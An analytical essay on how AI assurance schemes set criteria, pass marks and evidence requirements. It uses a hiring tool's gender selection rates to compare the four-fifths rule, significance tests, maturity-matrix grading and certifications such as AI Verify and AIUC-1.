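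In one of the paper's scenarios, a hiring system displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. If the hiring tool worked like this, it could select men and women at equal rates but put most of the women on page two. The vendor's figures would look fine even though the women would get fewer interviews. If the vendor has to justify using "selected" as the positive outcome, it has to address this problem, or at least the auditor can raise it.

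Related sub-criteria require the company to list every setting that a user can change, say which ones affect outcomes, justify their default values, and disclose the settings used in the analysis. These disclosures would help reveal whether a vendor's tool looks fair only at an unusual cut-off.

Three governance criteria require the company to make a person or, preferably, a committee accountable for the risk of disparate impact, to define that party's duties, and to show that the party has carried them out. The party must have real influence over changes to the product, and it must have been doing its job before the audit started, so that a company cannot appoint one just for the audit.

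**Risk assessment.** The other three criteria require a recent assessment that identifies risks of bias and evaluates them properly. The company must look for bias at every stage of the system's life and consider how the risks affect different groups of people. It must rate the risks on more than one dimension, such as likelihood and severity.

The law requires neither governance nor risk assessment. Lam and colleagues defend adding them as prerequisites for a rigorous disparate-impact analysis, arguing that an auditor can't otherwise tell whether the company did the analysis with care. This argument is weaker for checking the current figures, because a vendor with no accountable committee may still have counted its 147 women correctly. The governance criteria are more useful for judging whether anyone will notice if the next version of the tool is worse.

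The paper's criteria don't fully meet its own definition, which calls for conditions that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion. Twelve of the 38 sub-criteria require the company to justify something, and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a justification is good enough. These sub-criteria show where auditors must use judgement more than they remove the need for it. That is a reasonable compromise, because setting one positive outcome for every hiring tool would be unambiguous but often wrong.

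The method also depends on the underlying law. An audit has little force if the legal requirements are too broad, and it can become a checklist exercise if they are too restrictive. Lam and colleagues put Local Law 144 in the restrictive category. The law specifies in detail how to disclose impact ratios but doesn't require anyone to act on the bias they reveal. An accountant could presume the criteria are suitable because they are set by law, and still miss most of what a job applicant would want to know.

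### Three other ways to set criteria

The German specification uses a model with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) published an early version for AI and proposed a label inspired by the energy-efficiency label. In Hauschke and Hildebrandt's version, a value such as fairness has several criteria. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions about the product, and each indicator has observables, which are possible answers graded from A (best) to G.

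One indicator for fairness is whether the company has metrics to track it. A company with no metrics gets a G, and one with a single metric gets an E. A company with several gets a D, or a C if they fully match its definition of fairness throughout the system's life. A B also requires the company to have developed the metrics with the people the system affects, including marginalised groups. An A also requires it to document the metrics well and make them transparent to the public. The hiring vendor would probably get an E, because its only metric is a comparison of men and women.

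The grade would still be E if the tool had selected 20 women instead of 147. The seven indicators on fairness during development grade how thoroughly the company has thought about fairness, consulted people and written things down, and none of them limits how unequal the results may be. The specification deliberately sets no minimum requirements and leaves companies, users and governments to set their own, so a buyer could demand at least a C. But a buyer who reads the grade as a measure of how equally the tool treats people will be misled.

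The value of fairness also covers more here than most employers would expect, including the working conditions of people who label data and whether the data centres used in development run on renewable energy. Both concerns are defensible, and their inclusion confirms that the criteria for a value are chosen.

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, ethics researchers in Karlsruhe, like the model but think it is missing a level. In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), they add principles between values and criteria. A value describes a desirable state, and a principle describes how people should act. They tried the extended model on a robot that surveys radiation hazards and an app that swaps faces, and they argue that the indicators have to change with the use even when the blueprint is shared. If they are right, a single list of fairness questions for all AI products will fit some of them badly.

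ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, leaves much more of the decision to the assessed organisation. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical Indian edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard uses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, such as a policy or a review procedure, and lists reference controls in an annex.

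The organisation first sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and checks them against the annex for omissions. It can add its own controls or leave out controls from the annex. It records the outcome in a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

So the hiring vendor could decide that a difference between men and women is an acceptable risk, get its management to approve that, and exclude a control because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. An auditor could challenge a poor justification, but the standard contains no figure to hold the vendor to. This flexibility lets a small vendor and a large bank both use the standard sensibly. However, two certified companies may have committed themselves to quite different things, and the certificate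 won't show the difference. A buyer should ask for the statement of applicability, which some companies, such as the software company SAP, publish.

Australia's technical standard for government AI specifies activities in 148 criteria, 90 required and 58 recommended, covering a system's life from design to decommissioning. An agency must identify how bias could arise, assess its effect on the particular use, and manage it. The agency must also select metrics suited to the system, but the criterion doesn't specify which. An assessor can therefore check fairly easily that the agency did each of these things, but has to judge whether it did them well. The standard only recommends involving users in the design, whereas in the German model a company can't get top marks on several fairness indicators without involving the people affected.

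Under these schemes, the same facts about the hiring tool could produce a poor grade for fairness metrics, a certificate for the vendor's management system and a completed list of activities. The employer would still need a criterion about results, like the one at the start of this section, to judge whether 147 is too few.

### Fixed criteria or room for judgement

When every assessor uses the same fixed criteria, an employer can compare the results for two tools, and an overseer can compare two assessors. Lam and colleagues add that some organisations run dozens or hundreds of algorithms and can't have a new audit method invented for each one.

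The better argument for writing the criteria first is that knowing the results can influence the choice of measure. Suppose the hiring vendor and its assessor have seen the test results but haven't yet chosen a measure. They could compare selection rates, compare average scores, or look only at applicants who met the minimum qualifications. Each choice is defensible, but at least one will probably make the tool look better, and even an honest assessor could drift towards it.

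Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice borrowed from science. Bogen advised fixing the acceptable range before the test, and pre-registration also fixes the questions and metrics in advance. Readers can then tell a real test from an explanation made up afterwards.

The same paper also contains most of the arguments against rigid criteria. One is Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to show. The hiring vendor, knowing that the criterion applies at the default cut-off, could choose a default at which the gap between men and women is small, even if nearly every employer uses a stricter cut-off. Lam and colleagues admit that companies could reverse-engineer their criteria too, though they didn't expect this to be an immediate concern.

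Another problem is that traditional standards take years to update. A criterion written for a tool that scores application forms may be useless for assessing one that interviews applicants by itself. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a narrow scope lets a company formally meet its commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined. They want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected, and they consider loosely structured red teaming essential for finding new kinds of failure.

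Pre-registration can coexist with an assessor's freedom to change course. Late changes do the most harm when they replace an unwelcome result. Adding a question does less harm, as long as the answer to the original question stays in the report. Similarly, under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change.

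Suppose the assessor of the hiring tool notices halfway through that the tool rarely selects people who have taken a career break. The assessor should be able to look into this, and should say in the report that the question came up during the assessment. The assessor should still include the comparison of men and women in the report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which a scheme keeps its general goals for years but revises its tests much more often. They also propose that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on the test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could plant distinctive "canary" data in the material to detect later whether a model had trained on it. The scheme can then publish its criteria while keeping the test questions private. The hiring tool's vendor, for example, would know that the assessor will compare men and women, but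 wouldn't see the applications beforehand.

VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) describes a voluntary standard that the German project MISSION AI produced for AI systems below the high-risk threshold. The standard translates six quality dimensions into criteria and verifiable measures. The company first analyses what needs protecting in the particular use, and this determines which requirements the test concentrates on. The catalogue of criteria is the same for everyone, which helps comparison. However, a company that runs the procedure itself could understate what needs protecting, so an outsider should check that first analysis with particular care.

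How much discretion to allow assessors depends on how well people understand the risk. Employers and regulators have compared selection rates between groups for decades, so letting each assessor of a hiring tool invent a new method would achieve little. For the most capable general-purpose systems, Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria existed. Strict criteria written now would mostly commit assessors to current guesses.

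### Who writes the criteria

The IAASB's list of sources for criteria includes laws, recognised expert bodies, journals, groups without a transparent process, firms that sell their criteria, and people who design them for a single engagement. The less open the process, the more work a practitioner may have to do to decide whether the criteria are suitable. If the criteria are designed for one engagement, the intended users or whoever commissioned the work should ideally acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. An employer should be wary if the vendor wrote the criteria and nobody consulted any employers.

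The main worry is capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Lam and colleagues consider this concern warranted because standards are a powerful way to establish what counts as normal practice. The concern applies to auditors as well as developers. Lam and colleagues' own criteria come from people who sell audits, and their paper describes a market where almost nothing stops an auditor from trying to win clients by making its audits as easy as possible to pass. An auditor in that market who adds governance criteria that the law doesn't require takes a commercial risk.

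The German specification shows who tends to take part in writing criteria. Bosch and an industry forum initiated it. Of the 17 experts in the project group, nine came from BASF, Siemens and SAP and four came from universities. The list includes no trade union. Hauschke and Hildebrandt state that this kind of document doesn't require all potential stakeholders to participate, and that no draft was published beforehand. An accountant would probably want to examine these criteria instead of presuming them suitable. MISSION AI's partners included PwC Germany and TÜV AI.Lab, whose expertise is in consulting and testing. Such firms stand to gain if customers start asking for tests.

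None of this proves that the criteria are bad. People who build and test AI systems know things that a committee of outsiders wouldn't, and criteria written without their help might be impossible to apply. The German group also produced indicators that its industrial members could find quite demanding, such as developing fairness metrics with marginalised groups. Still, a company can more easily agree to document its fairness work than to accept a limit on unequal results, and the specification asks for a lot of this documentation but sets no such limit.

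For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a standard-setting body whose board has significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It would have several sources of funding, and more than one government could appoint and remove board members. Brundage and colleagues also allow auditors to draw criteria partly from companies' own commitments. A company that has promised very little can easily meet criteria based on its promises, so auditors also need criteria that the company didn't choose.

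## Choosing scales, pass marks and rules for combining results

The criterion for the hiring tool requires selection rates "close enough to meet the scheme's pass mark", but the scheme has no pass mark yet. The scheme also needs a scale for recording results and, if it covers more than fairness, a rule for combining them.

### Met, graded or measured

The simplest scale has two values, met and not met. Lam and colleagues argue that an effective audit needs a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act. However, a tool that barely meets the criterion gets the same result as one that selects men and women equally often. The assessor makes only one decision, but for a tool close to the line, the whole result depends on it.

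A graded scale, such as 1 to 4, shows some of that difference and gives the vendor something to work towards. It also gives the assessor more boundaries to judge, since four levels have three. The numbers only put the levels in order. Going from 1 to 2 may be a much bigger improvement than going from 3 to 4, but anyone who averages the scores assumes the steps are equal.

A measured quantity keeps the most information. The hiring tool selected 30% of the men and 24.5% of the women, which gives an impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) of 0.82. Two assessors who calculate this ratio from the same records will get the same number, but a different measure can give a different impression. The same tool rejected 75.5% of the women and 70% of the men, so a vendor could truthfully report that women were only 1.08 times as likely to be rejected. A measured quantity also leaves the reader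 to decide whether 0.82 is good enough, and most employers don't know how to judge that.

### A maturity matrix with four levels

Kim and colleagues' framework is a good example of a graded scale because they published the whole rubric and the rule for turning it into a grade.

Their assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then fills in a maturity matrix. The report template lists 41 subcategories across five stages, from the original idea to monitoring. Each subcategory gets a process rating for how the team worked, based on the interviews, and an outcome rating for what the work produced, based on the collected material. That makes 82 ratings, all on the same four levels.

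The rows on impact assessment, from the testing stage, show how this works:

| Level | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Lagging | The team hasn't evaluated who benefits and whom the system harms | The benefits don't outweigh the harms |
| 2, Basic | The team has evaluated some impacts | The team has identified some harms and benefits, without a full analysis |
| 3, Intermediate | The team has evaluated the most consequential and likely impacts | Some comparison shows that the benefits outweigh the harms, and the team has piloted some remedies |
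| 4, Industry-Leading | The team has evaluated all potential impacts | A full assessment shows that the benefits outweigh the harms, with comprehensive remedies and monitoring plans |

Scoring process and outcome separately fixes a weakness of the German fairness grades, which measured how carefully a company had worked but set no limit on unequal results. With separate scores, a team could get a 4 for process because it examined every impact, and a 1 for outcome because it found more harm than good.

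The outcome column has its own problem, though, because it mixes how good the system is with how much anyone knows about it. Level 1 describes a bad result, while level 2 describes an incomplete analysis. A team that investigates properly and finds that its system does more harm than good gets a 1, but a team that stops after listing a few harms can get a 2, so the column could reward less thorough investigation.

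Small wording errors matter in a rubric like this. In the testing stage, the outcome row on stakeholder engagement gives the top level when "all of the input" from stakeholders "has not been incorporated". An assessor who followed the text literally would give the best rating to a team that ignored all stakeholder input. This is surely a misprint, since the matching row for deployment states the condition correctly.

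### From 82 ratings to one grade

The assessor gives the whole system one of four grades, numbered differently from the levels in the matrix:

1. Inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. Adequate access and baseline compliance, without evidence of best practice.
4. Adequate access and compliance with best practice.

Each stage gets a grade too. If the assessor can't rate a subcategory because they lack access, the stage gets grade 1. Otherwise, any Lagging rating gives the stage grade 2. If the lowest rating is Basic, the stage gets grade 3, and if every rating is Intermediate or better, it gets grade 4. The system's overall grade is the lowest grade any of its stages gets.

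This lowest-score rule has some odd effects. A system with 81 Industry-Leading ratings and one Basic gets grade 3, while a system rated Intermediate throughout gets grade 4. Kim and colleagues also intend all subcategories to count equally, so a team that failed to document its testing would be marked down as much as a team with no way to switch off a harmful model.

The rule is also ambiguous because it applies to "any subcategory rating (for both process and output)". This probably means that a 1 in either column is enough, but a reader could take it to require a 1 in both. The two readings could produce different grades for the whole system if a subcategory had a 1 for process and a 3 for outcome.

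Including "inadequate access" among the grades is a good idea, because a vendor that hides its worst documents gets the bottom grade and so can't improve its result by hiding them. But unlike grades 2 to 4, grade 1 describes the assessment rather than the system, so a buyer who sees "1 out of 4" will probably think the assessor found serious problems, even if the assessor found none.

The single grade loses a lot of detail, but the report template keeps it by showing every rating. The report also recommends steps for each subcategory rated Lagging or Basic, using the matrix's description of the next level up. A vendor could follow those steps even if it disagreed with the grade.

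### What the pilots and interviews found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people who had worked on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. They also interviewed seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing.

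The interviews revealed problems that testing the model alone would have missed. Business leaders had pushed for the document tool partly to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. Its developers hadn't adequately consulted its intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know what happened to people after the model's recommendations but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what people remembered about both projects. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable early, before a team has built the wrong tool.

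These findings are useful, but they mostly support the interviews. The researchers didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the pilots hardly tested the outcome half of the matrix. An outside assessor who had only these interviews would have to give the grade "inadequate access". The researchers also ran the pilots themselves, and had used the document tool to help design the matrix before applying the matrix to that tool. They didn't interview anyone from the communities the systems affected.

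They then interviewed six experts, three with backgrounds in financial services, two from car making and one from a non-profit. Most found the framework sound and easy to learn. Three thought assessors could make errors, for example because professionals judge differently, and one of them said the errors could be "quite severe" for a risky system. The same expert thought the framework suited general-purpose AI less well, and another found it too high-level. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The experts gave these opinions after a presentation of about ten minutes, and none had used the framework.

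Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that properly testing effectiveness would mean following organisations over several years. The pilots suggest that the questions are worth asking, but they don't yet show that a system graded 4 is better than one graded 2.

### When one score is bad

Suppose a different hiring tool scores 4 for accuracy, security, documentation and human oversight, and 1 for fairness. Its average is 3.4. Another tool that scores 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 has the same average, so an employer who saw only the averages couldn't tell which tool had the serious problem. A lowest-score rule would give the first tool 1 and the second 3.

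The lowest-score rule hides differences in a tool's other scores. The tool with four excellent scores gets the same 1 as a tool that scores 1 on everything. A vendor that started with five failures and fixed four of them would see no change in its result, so the rule gives vendors little incentive to make partial improvements.

Dropping a system to grade 2 for a single Lagging rating also makes the grade sensitive to rare assessor errors. Suppose an assessor using Kim and colleagues' matrix wrongly gives a Lagging rating 1% of the time, and the errors are independent. With 82 ratings, a system that deserves no Lagging ratings would have a 56% chance of getting at least one, and so of falling to grade 2.

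As a compromise, a scheme could give fairness more weight than documentation, but the effect is limited. If fairness carries a share *w* of the total weight, the first tool's average is 4 − 3*w*. Giving fairness half the weight lowers the average only to 2.5. The average doesn't fall below 2 until fairness carries more than two-thirds of the weight, which leaves less than a third for everything else.

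A more direct method is to set a few must-pass criteria, which a system has to meet whatever its other scores, and average the rest. Lam and colleagues' definition makes every criterion must-pass. That suits a law, since a company can't make up for breaking one provision by obeying another especially well. It suits a broad rubric less well, because errors accumulate across the criteria.

The choice of rule also determines who is harmed when the result is wrong. Averaging tends to pass tools that should fail, which harms whoever depends on the weak factor. Here, that is the women whom the tool rejects, and its excellent security doesn't help them. The lowest-score rule tends to fail tools that should pass, so the vendor loses sales, and applicants may also lose out if the employer goes back to a less fair way of choosing. It seems reasonable to make a criterion must-pass when failing it harms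 people who had no say in choosing the tool, and to average criteria such as documentation quality.

The 1978 US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* contain a "bottom line" rule that lets a good overall result excuse a bad component (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). If an employer's whole selection process has no adverse impact on a group, federal agencies will not usually examine the separate steps. There are exceptions, such as height requirements that courts have found unrelated to the job.

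Suppose an employer's applicants resembled those in the vendor's test, and recruiters then hired 30 of the 180 men and 30 of the 147 women the tool selected. The overall hiring rate would be 5% for each group, so the agencies would usually take no action over the tool. But any women the tool had wrongly rejected would still not get an interview.

### The pass mark for the hiring tool

The same guidelines set out the four-fifths rule, the best-known pass mark in hiring. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The men's rate is 30%, so the women's rate must be at least 24%, or 144 women. The tool selected 147 women, so it passes.

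A significance test asks instead how easily chance could explain the gap. Across both groups, the tool selected 327 of 1,200 applicants, or 27.25%. If that were the true rate for men and women alike, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates (roughly, how much it varies by chance between tests of this size) would be:

√(0.2725 × 0.7275 × (1/600 + 1/600)) ≈ 0.0257

The actual difference is 0.055, which is about 2.14 standard errors (a z of 2.14). If the tool selected men and women at the same rate, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of such tests. By the usual convention, anything under 5% counts as statistically significant, so the tool fails this test.

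A confidence interval helps to explain the conflict by giving a range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. The standard calculation uses the ratio's logarithm, which has a standard error of √(0.755/147 + 0.70/180), or about 0.095. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.68 to 0.98, which excludes 1 (equal rates) but includes 0.8. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the tool favours men, but it can't show whether the true ratio is above or below four-fifths.

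A scheme could therefore choose at least three pass marks, all of which sound reasonable. With 180 of 600 men selected, they work out as follows:

| Pass mark | Fewest women the tool must select | Result with 147 |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio is at least four-fifths | 144 | Pass |
| The difference isn't statistically significant | 150 | Fail |
| The whole 95% interval is at or above four-fifths | 172 | Fail |

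Under the strictest mark, the vendor must show that the ratio is acceptable, whereas under the significance test, the critic must show that a difference exists.

Both common tests can give misleading results at some sample sizes. With 200 men and 200 women and the same selection rates, z would be only 1.24 and the tool would pass the significance test, so a vendor could improve its chance of passing by testing fewer people. With 60,000 of each, a tool that selected 30% of men and 29% of women would fail, although its ratio would be 0.97. The four-fifths rule, by contrast, can fail a tool because of chance differences in a small sample. If a tool selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would be 0.67, but changing the result for one man and one woman would make the rates equal. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006)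 reports simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact where the groups didn't differ.

The US guidelines allow for both problems. A gap smaller than the four-fifths mark can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't significant. Even when there is adverse impact, an employer can defend a selection procedure by validating it, for example by showing that it predicts job performance. A scheme that copies only the number 0.8 uses a starting point for investigation as a final judgement.

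US courts have used both tests, and the two often give opposite answers. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court declined to require practical significance. New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't settle which test to use either, since nobody has to act on the ratios companies disclose. Lam and colleagues added the significance test in their criteria themselves.

### The guidelines in 2026

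EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing rules on adverse impact might apply to AI selection tools under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that the guidelines behind those rules were still in effect but called their reading of the law unconstitutional. It argued that unequal results should create liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and that the guidelines push employers towards decisions based on race.

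The EEOC then planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations in July.

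Title VII would remain in force after rescission. National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims over unequal results, and that local requirements for bias audits would remain. But a scheme that adopted the four-fifths mark only because a federal agency endorsed it now needs another justification. The hiring tool's scheme already needed one because the applicants in the test were in the UK.

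If the scheme had adopted the guidelines' full wording before the test, the tool would normally pass, because its ratio of 0.82 is above four-fifths. But the difference is statistically significant, so the result would depend on whether the difference is also significant in practice, and the wording doesn't define practical significance.

One assessor could reasonably fail the tool because it selected 33 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. At that gap, a large employer with 50,000 female applicants could expect to turn away about 2,750 more women. Another assessor could reasonably pass the tool because the ratio is above the pass mark the scheme chose and the true gap may be very small. A bigger test might not help them agree, because with ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would still include four-fifths, running from about 0.77 to 0.87.

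## Tying each criterion to evidence that can be checked

The hiring tool passes the four-fifths rule by a margin of three women. If the vendor had wrongly recorded four women as selected, the tool should have failed, but the assessor couldn't detect the mistake from the criterion or the pass mark. So for each criterion, a scheme also has to specify what evidence the assessor needs and how to check it.

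### How much evidence is enough

Evidence has to be sufficient as well as appropriate, and how much is sufficient depends on what people will do with the conclusion. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, express this as a rule. Let *D* be a decision, such as putting a system into use, and *E* the available evidence. An organisation should take the decision only if

Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*)

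where Conf is the confidence that the evidence justifies, from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold that rises with the stakes. The organisation has to set the threshold in advance.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, so it can compare the results with its earlier practice. It also logs each time a clinician overrules the model, and keeps records that an outsider can check. Hospital B let clinicians use the model where they found it helpful, and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only Hospital A can defend a confident decision to use the model.

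The rule doesn't include a method for calculating Conf, which is left to later work, but it explains why two vendors with identical test results can deserve different conclusions.

Judging whether evidence is sufficient is hard even in a mature profession like financial auditing. Journal of Accountancy reports that the US board overseeing audits of public companies found significantly fewer audits without sufficient appropriate evidence in its 2025 inspections than in 2024. But some auditors still signed opinions they couldn't properly support, despite having detailed standards on evidence. AI auditors have fewer standards to follow and more to judge. Lam and colleagues expect them to check whether a test was large enough to detect a difference, whether the company's reasons for its choices are reasonable, and whether the company is trying to deceive them.

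### Six ways to get evidence

The table starts with the method that depends most on the assessed organisation's word.

| Method | With the hiring tool | What the assessor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asks the engineers how they ran the test | Nearly everything |
| Inspection | Reads the test report and the settings file | That the documents are genuine and complete |
| Observation | Watches an engineer run the test | That the engineer does the same when nobody is watching |
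| Recalculation | Works out the selection rates from the vendor's records | That the records are true |
| Repeating a procedure | Runs the vendor's test again on the same applications | That the vendor chose the applications fairly |
| Independent testing | Runs the tool on applications the assessor collected | That this is the version customers get |

The order is only approximate, because the source of the evidence matters as well as the method. An employer's own count of the applications it sent to the vendor is better evidence than the vendor's summary, although the assessor inspects a document in both cases. Observation can also miss problems. Lam and colleagues allow an auditor to verify a result by watching the company redo its bias calculation during an interview. This would probably expose an invented number, but the auditor wouldn't see whether the applications had been chosen to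 produce a favourable result.

Interviews are at the top of the table, but they can be very useful, as they were in Kim and colleagues' pilots. Although they are poor as the only support for a conclusion, they help assessors find out where to look. For example, an engineer might mention a failed test that doesn't appear in any file, and the assessor can then ask for the logs from that week.

### Testing the system or checking the vendor's tests

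Lam and colleagues distinguish two approaches to an audit. In direct assessment, the auditor carries out work such as technical tests and risk assessments. Technical tests require access to the model, in full or through an intermediary, and risk assessments require access to people such as those the model affects. In indirect verification, the company does the work and submits evidence of it, and the auditor judges the quality of the company's procedures, policies and institutional structures.

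The criteria for hiring tools were designed for indirect verification, in which auditors check a company's evidence instead of running the tests themselves. This is efficient because a company with an internal audit team already produces much of the evidence. It also supports independence, since auditors who run a test may lack the distance to judge whether they ran it well. Direct assessment may still protect better against rubber stamping, where an auditor approves whatever the company submits.

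The argument from efficiency is convincing. The argument from independence is weaker, because a second auditor can review the first auditor's test, while it is much harder for anyone to review evidence that the company decided not to submit. Lam and colleagues also accept a mixture of the two approaches, which would take fairly little work for the hiring tool. The assessor could pick 100 of the 1,200 applications at random, run them through the tool and compare each decision with the vendor's record. A sample of 100 is too small to compare men and women reliably, but if the vendor had recorded 5% of the decisions wrongly, the assessor would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

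### An evidence map for one criterion

An evidence map is a table that lists the evidence for a criterion and how the assessor will check each item. The map below covers the selection-rate criterion and would suit reasonable assurance, which requires more checking than the limited assurance in the scope statement.

| Item | Source | System version | Date | How the assessor verifies it | What would count against it |
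|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file and run log | Vendor's test server | 2.1, default cut-off | 14 July 2026 | Compares the software and settings with a customer's copy | Customers get a different default |
| 1,200 applications | Three employers | Not applicable | January to June 2026 | Asks the employers for their own lists | The vendor left out some applications without a good reason |
| Sex of each applicant | Applicants' answers on a form | Not applicable | January to June 2026 | Compares a random sample with the original forms | The vendor guessed from first names |
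| Definition of "selected" | Vendor's test plan | 2.1 | 1 July 2026 | Reads the plan's edit history | The vendor changed the definition after the test |
| Decision on each applicant | Output of the test | 2.1, default cut-off | 14 July 2026 | Recounts everyone and reruns 100 applications | The totals aren't 180 and 147, or a rerun gives a different decision |

The assessor should fill in the last column before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, an assessor who finds that the vendor guessed applicants' sex from their names may be tempted to decide that this doesn't matter. If the output came from version 2.0, the assessor can see from the version column that the counts are for a different tool.

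A map with only vendor-supplied evidence will tend to favour the vendor. The assessor can add rows for complaints from rejected applicants, selection rates at employers already using the tool, and earlier test runs. Earlier runs matter a lot for a tool this close to the pass mark. A tool whose true ratio is exactly four-fifths would pass about half the time, so a vendor that tested it on five separate groups of applicants would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one passing result to submit.

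### What a "Yes" means in AI Verify

Singapore's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles, including fairness, transparency and human oversight. Each checklist item states an outcome, a process for achieving it, and the evidence that would validate the process. The company marks the process "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can explain its answer.

Some of the evidence is quite specific. For example, the evidence for logging all model inputs and outputs is a set of records showing the system's decisions or recommendations and whether a human accepted or rejected them. An assessor could use these records to check whether recruiters ever reject the hiring tool's recommendations.

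Other items require much less than the outcome they support. One outcome is that the company tells users whenever an incident occurs, but the required evidence is a communication plan. A company could have an excellent plan and never have told anyone about an incident.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) is a sample report on a mock model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. It lists 85 process checks, with 32 marked "Yes", 29 "No" and 24 "Not Applicable". A "Yes" means the company has documentary evidence that it implemented the process. But the company can fill in the checklist itself, so without an outside check, a "Yes" proves only that the company says it has the document. Even if an auditor reads the document, it may not show that the process works.

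Leaving out the checks the company marked "Not Applicable" raises its share of "Yes" answers from 38% to 52%. An assessor should therefore examine the reasons for "Not Applicable" as carefully as the documents behind a "Yes".

The sample report also includes technical tests, and its summary page shows that 3 out of 3 were "successfully run". This means only that the software finished running them, but a reader who saw just the summary could easily take 3 out of 3 for a perfect score. In one test, the software altered the data slightly to check the model's robustness, and the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The report does state, eight pages later, that the model may not be robust.

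### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, adds outside auditors and repeated tests. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, often with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

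The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first gathers the company's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, then helps the company fix any gaps. An outside auditor examines the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar audit of a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

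The tests can be extensive. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports thousands of scenarios designed to make the agent misbehave, with new tests at least every quarter. KPMG reported more than 900 technical tests on an agent that interviews its staff to collect their expertise.

A "Yes" here is stronger than a self-reported "Yes" in AI Verify. It means an outsider examined the controls and the agent did well enough in AIUC's scenarios on the date of the last test. Quarterly testing limits how out of date that result can get, but an agent that is updated every week will still go through several versions between tests. A KPMG spokesperson quoted by CFO Dive called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it doesn't eliminate risks.

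AIUC has a lot of control over the result, because it helps applicants prepare, tests their agents, accredits the auditors and issues the certificates. The company seeking the certificate also sets the scope and chooses the auditor. AIUC's insurance business may give it some reason to be strict, since it could lose money by insuring an agent it had certified too easily. A buyer should still ask which agent and which uses the certificate covers.

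In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners called it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the accountants' established report on an organisation's controls over its information systems. The certification is still a pilot, and Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

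A SOC report gives customers independent assurance that a supplier's controls are suitably designed and operate effectively. If a vendor of hiring software has a control requiring two managers to approve each release, the accountant could correctly find that this always happened, even if the managers approved a biased release. AIUC-1 would add tests of an agent's behaviour, but an employer would still have to ask whether anyone compared selection rates for men and women.

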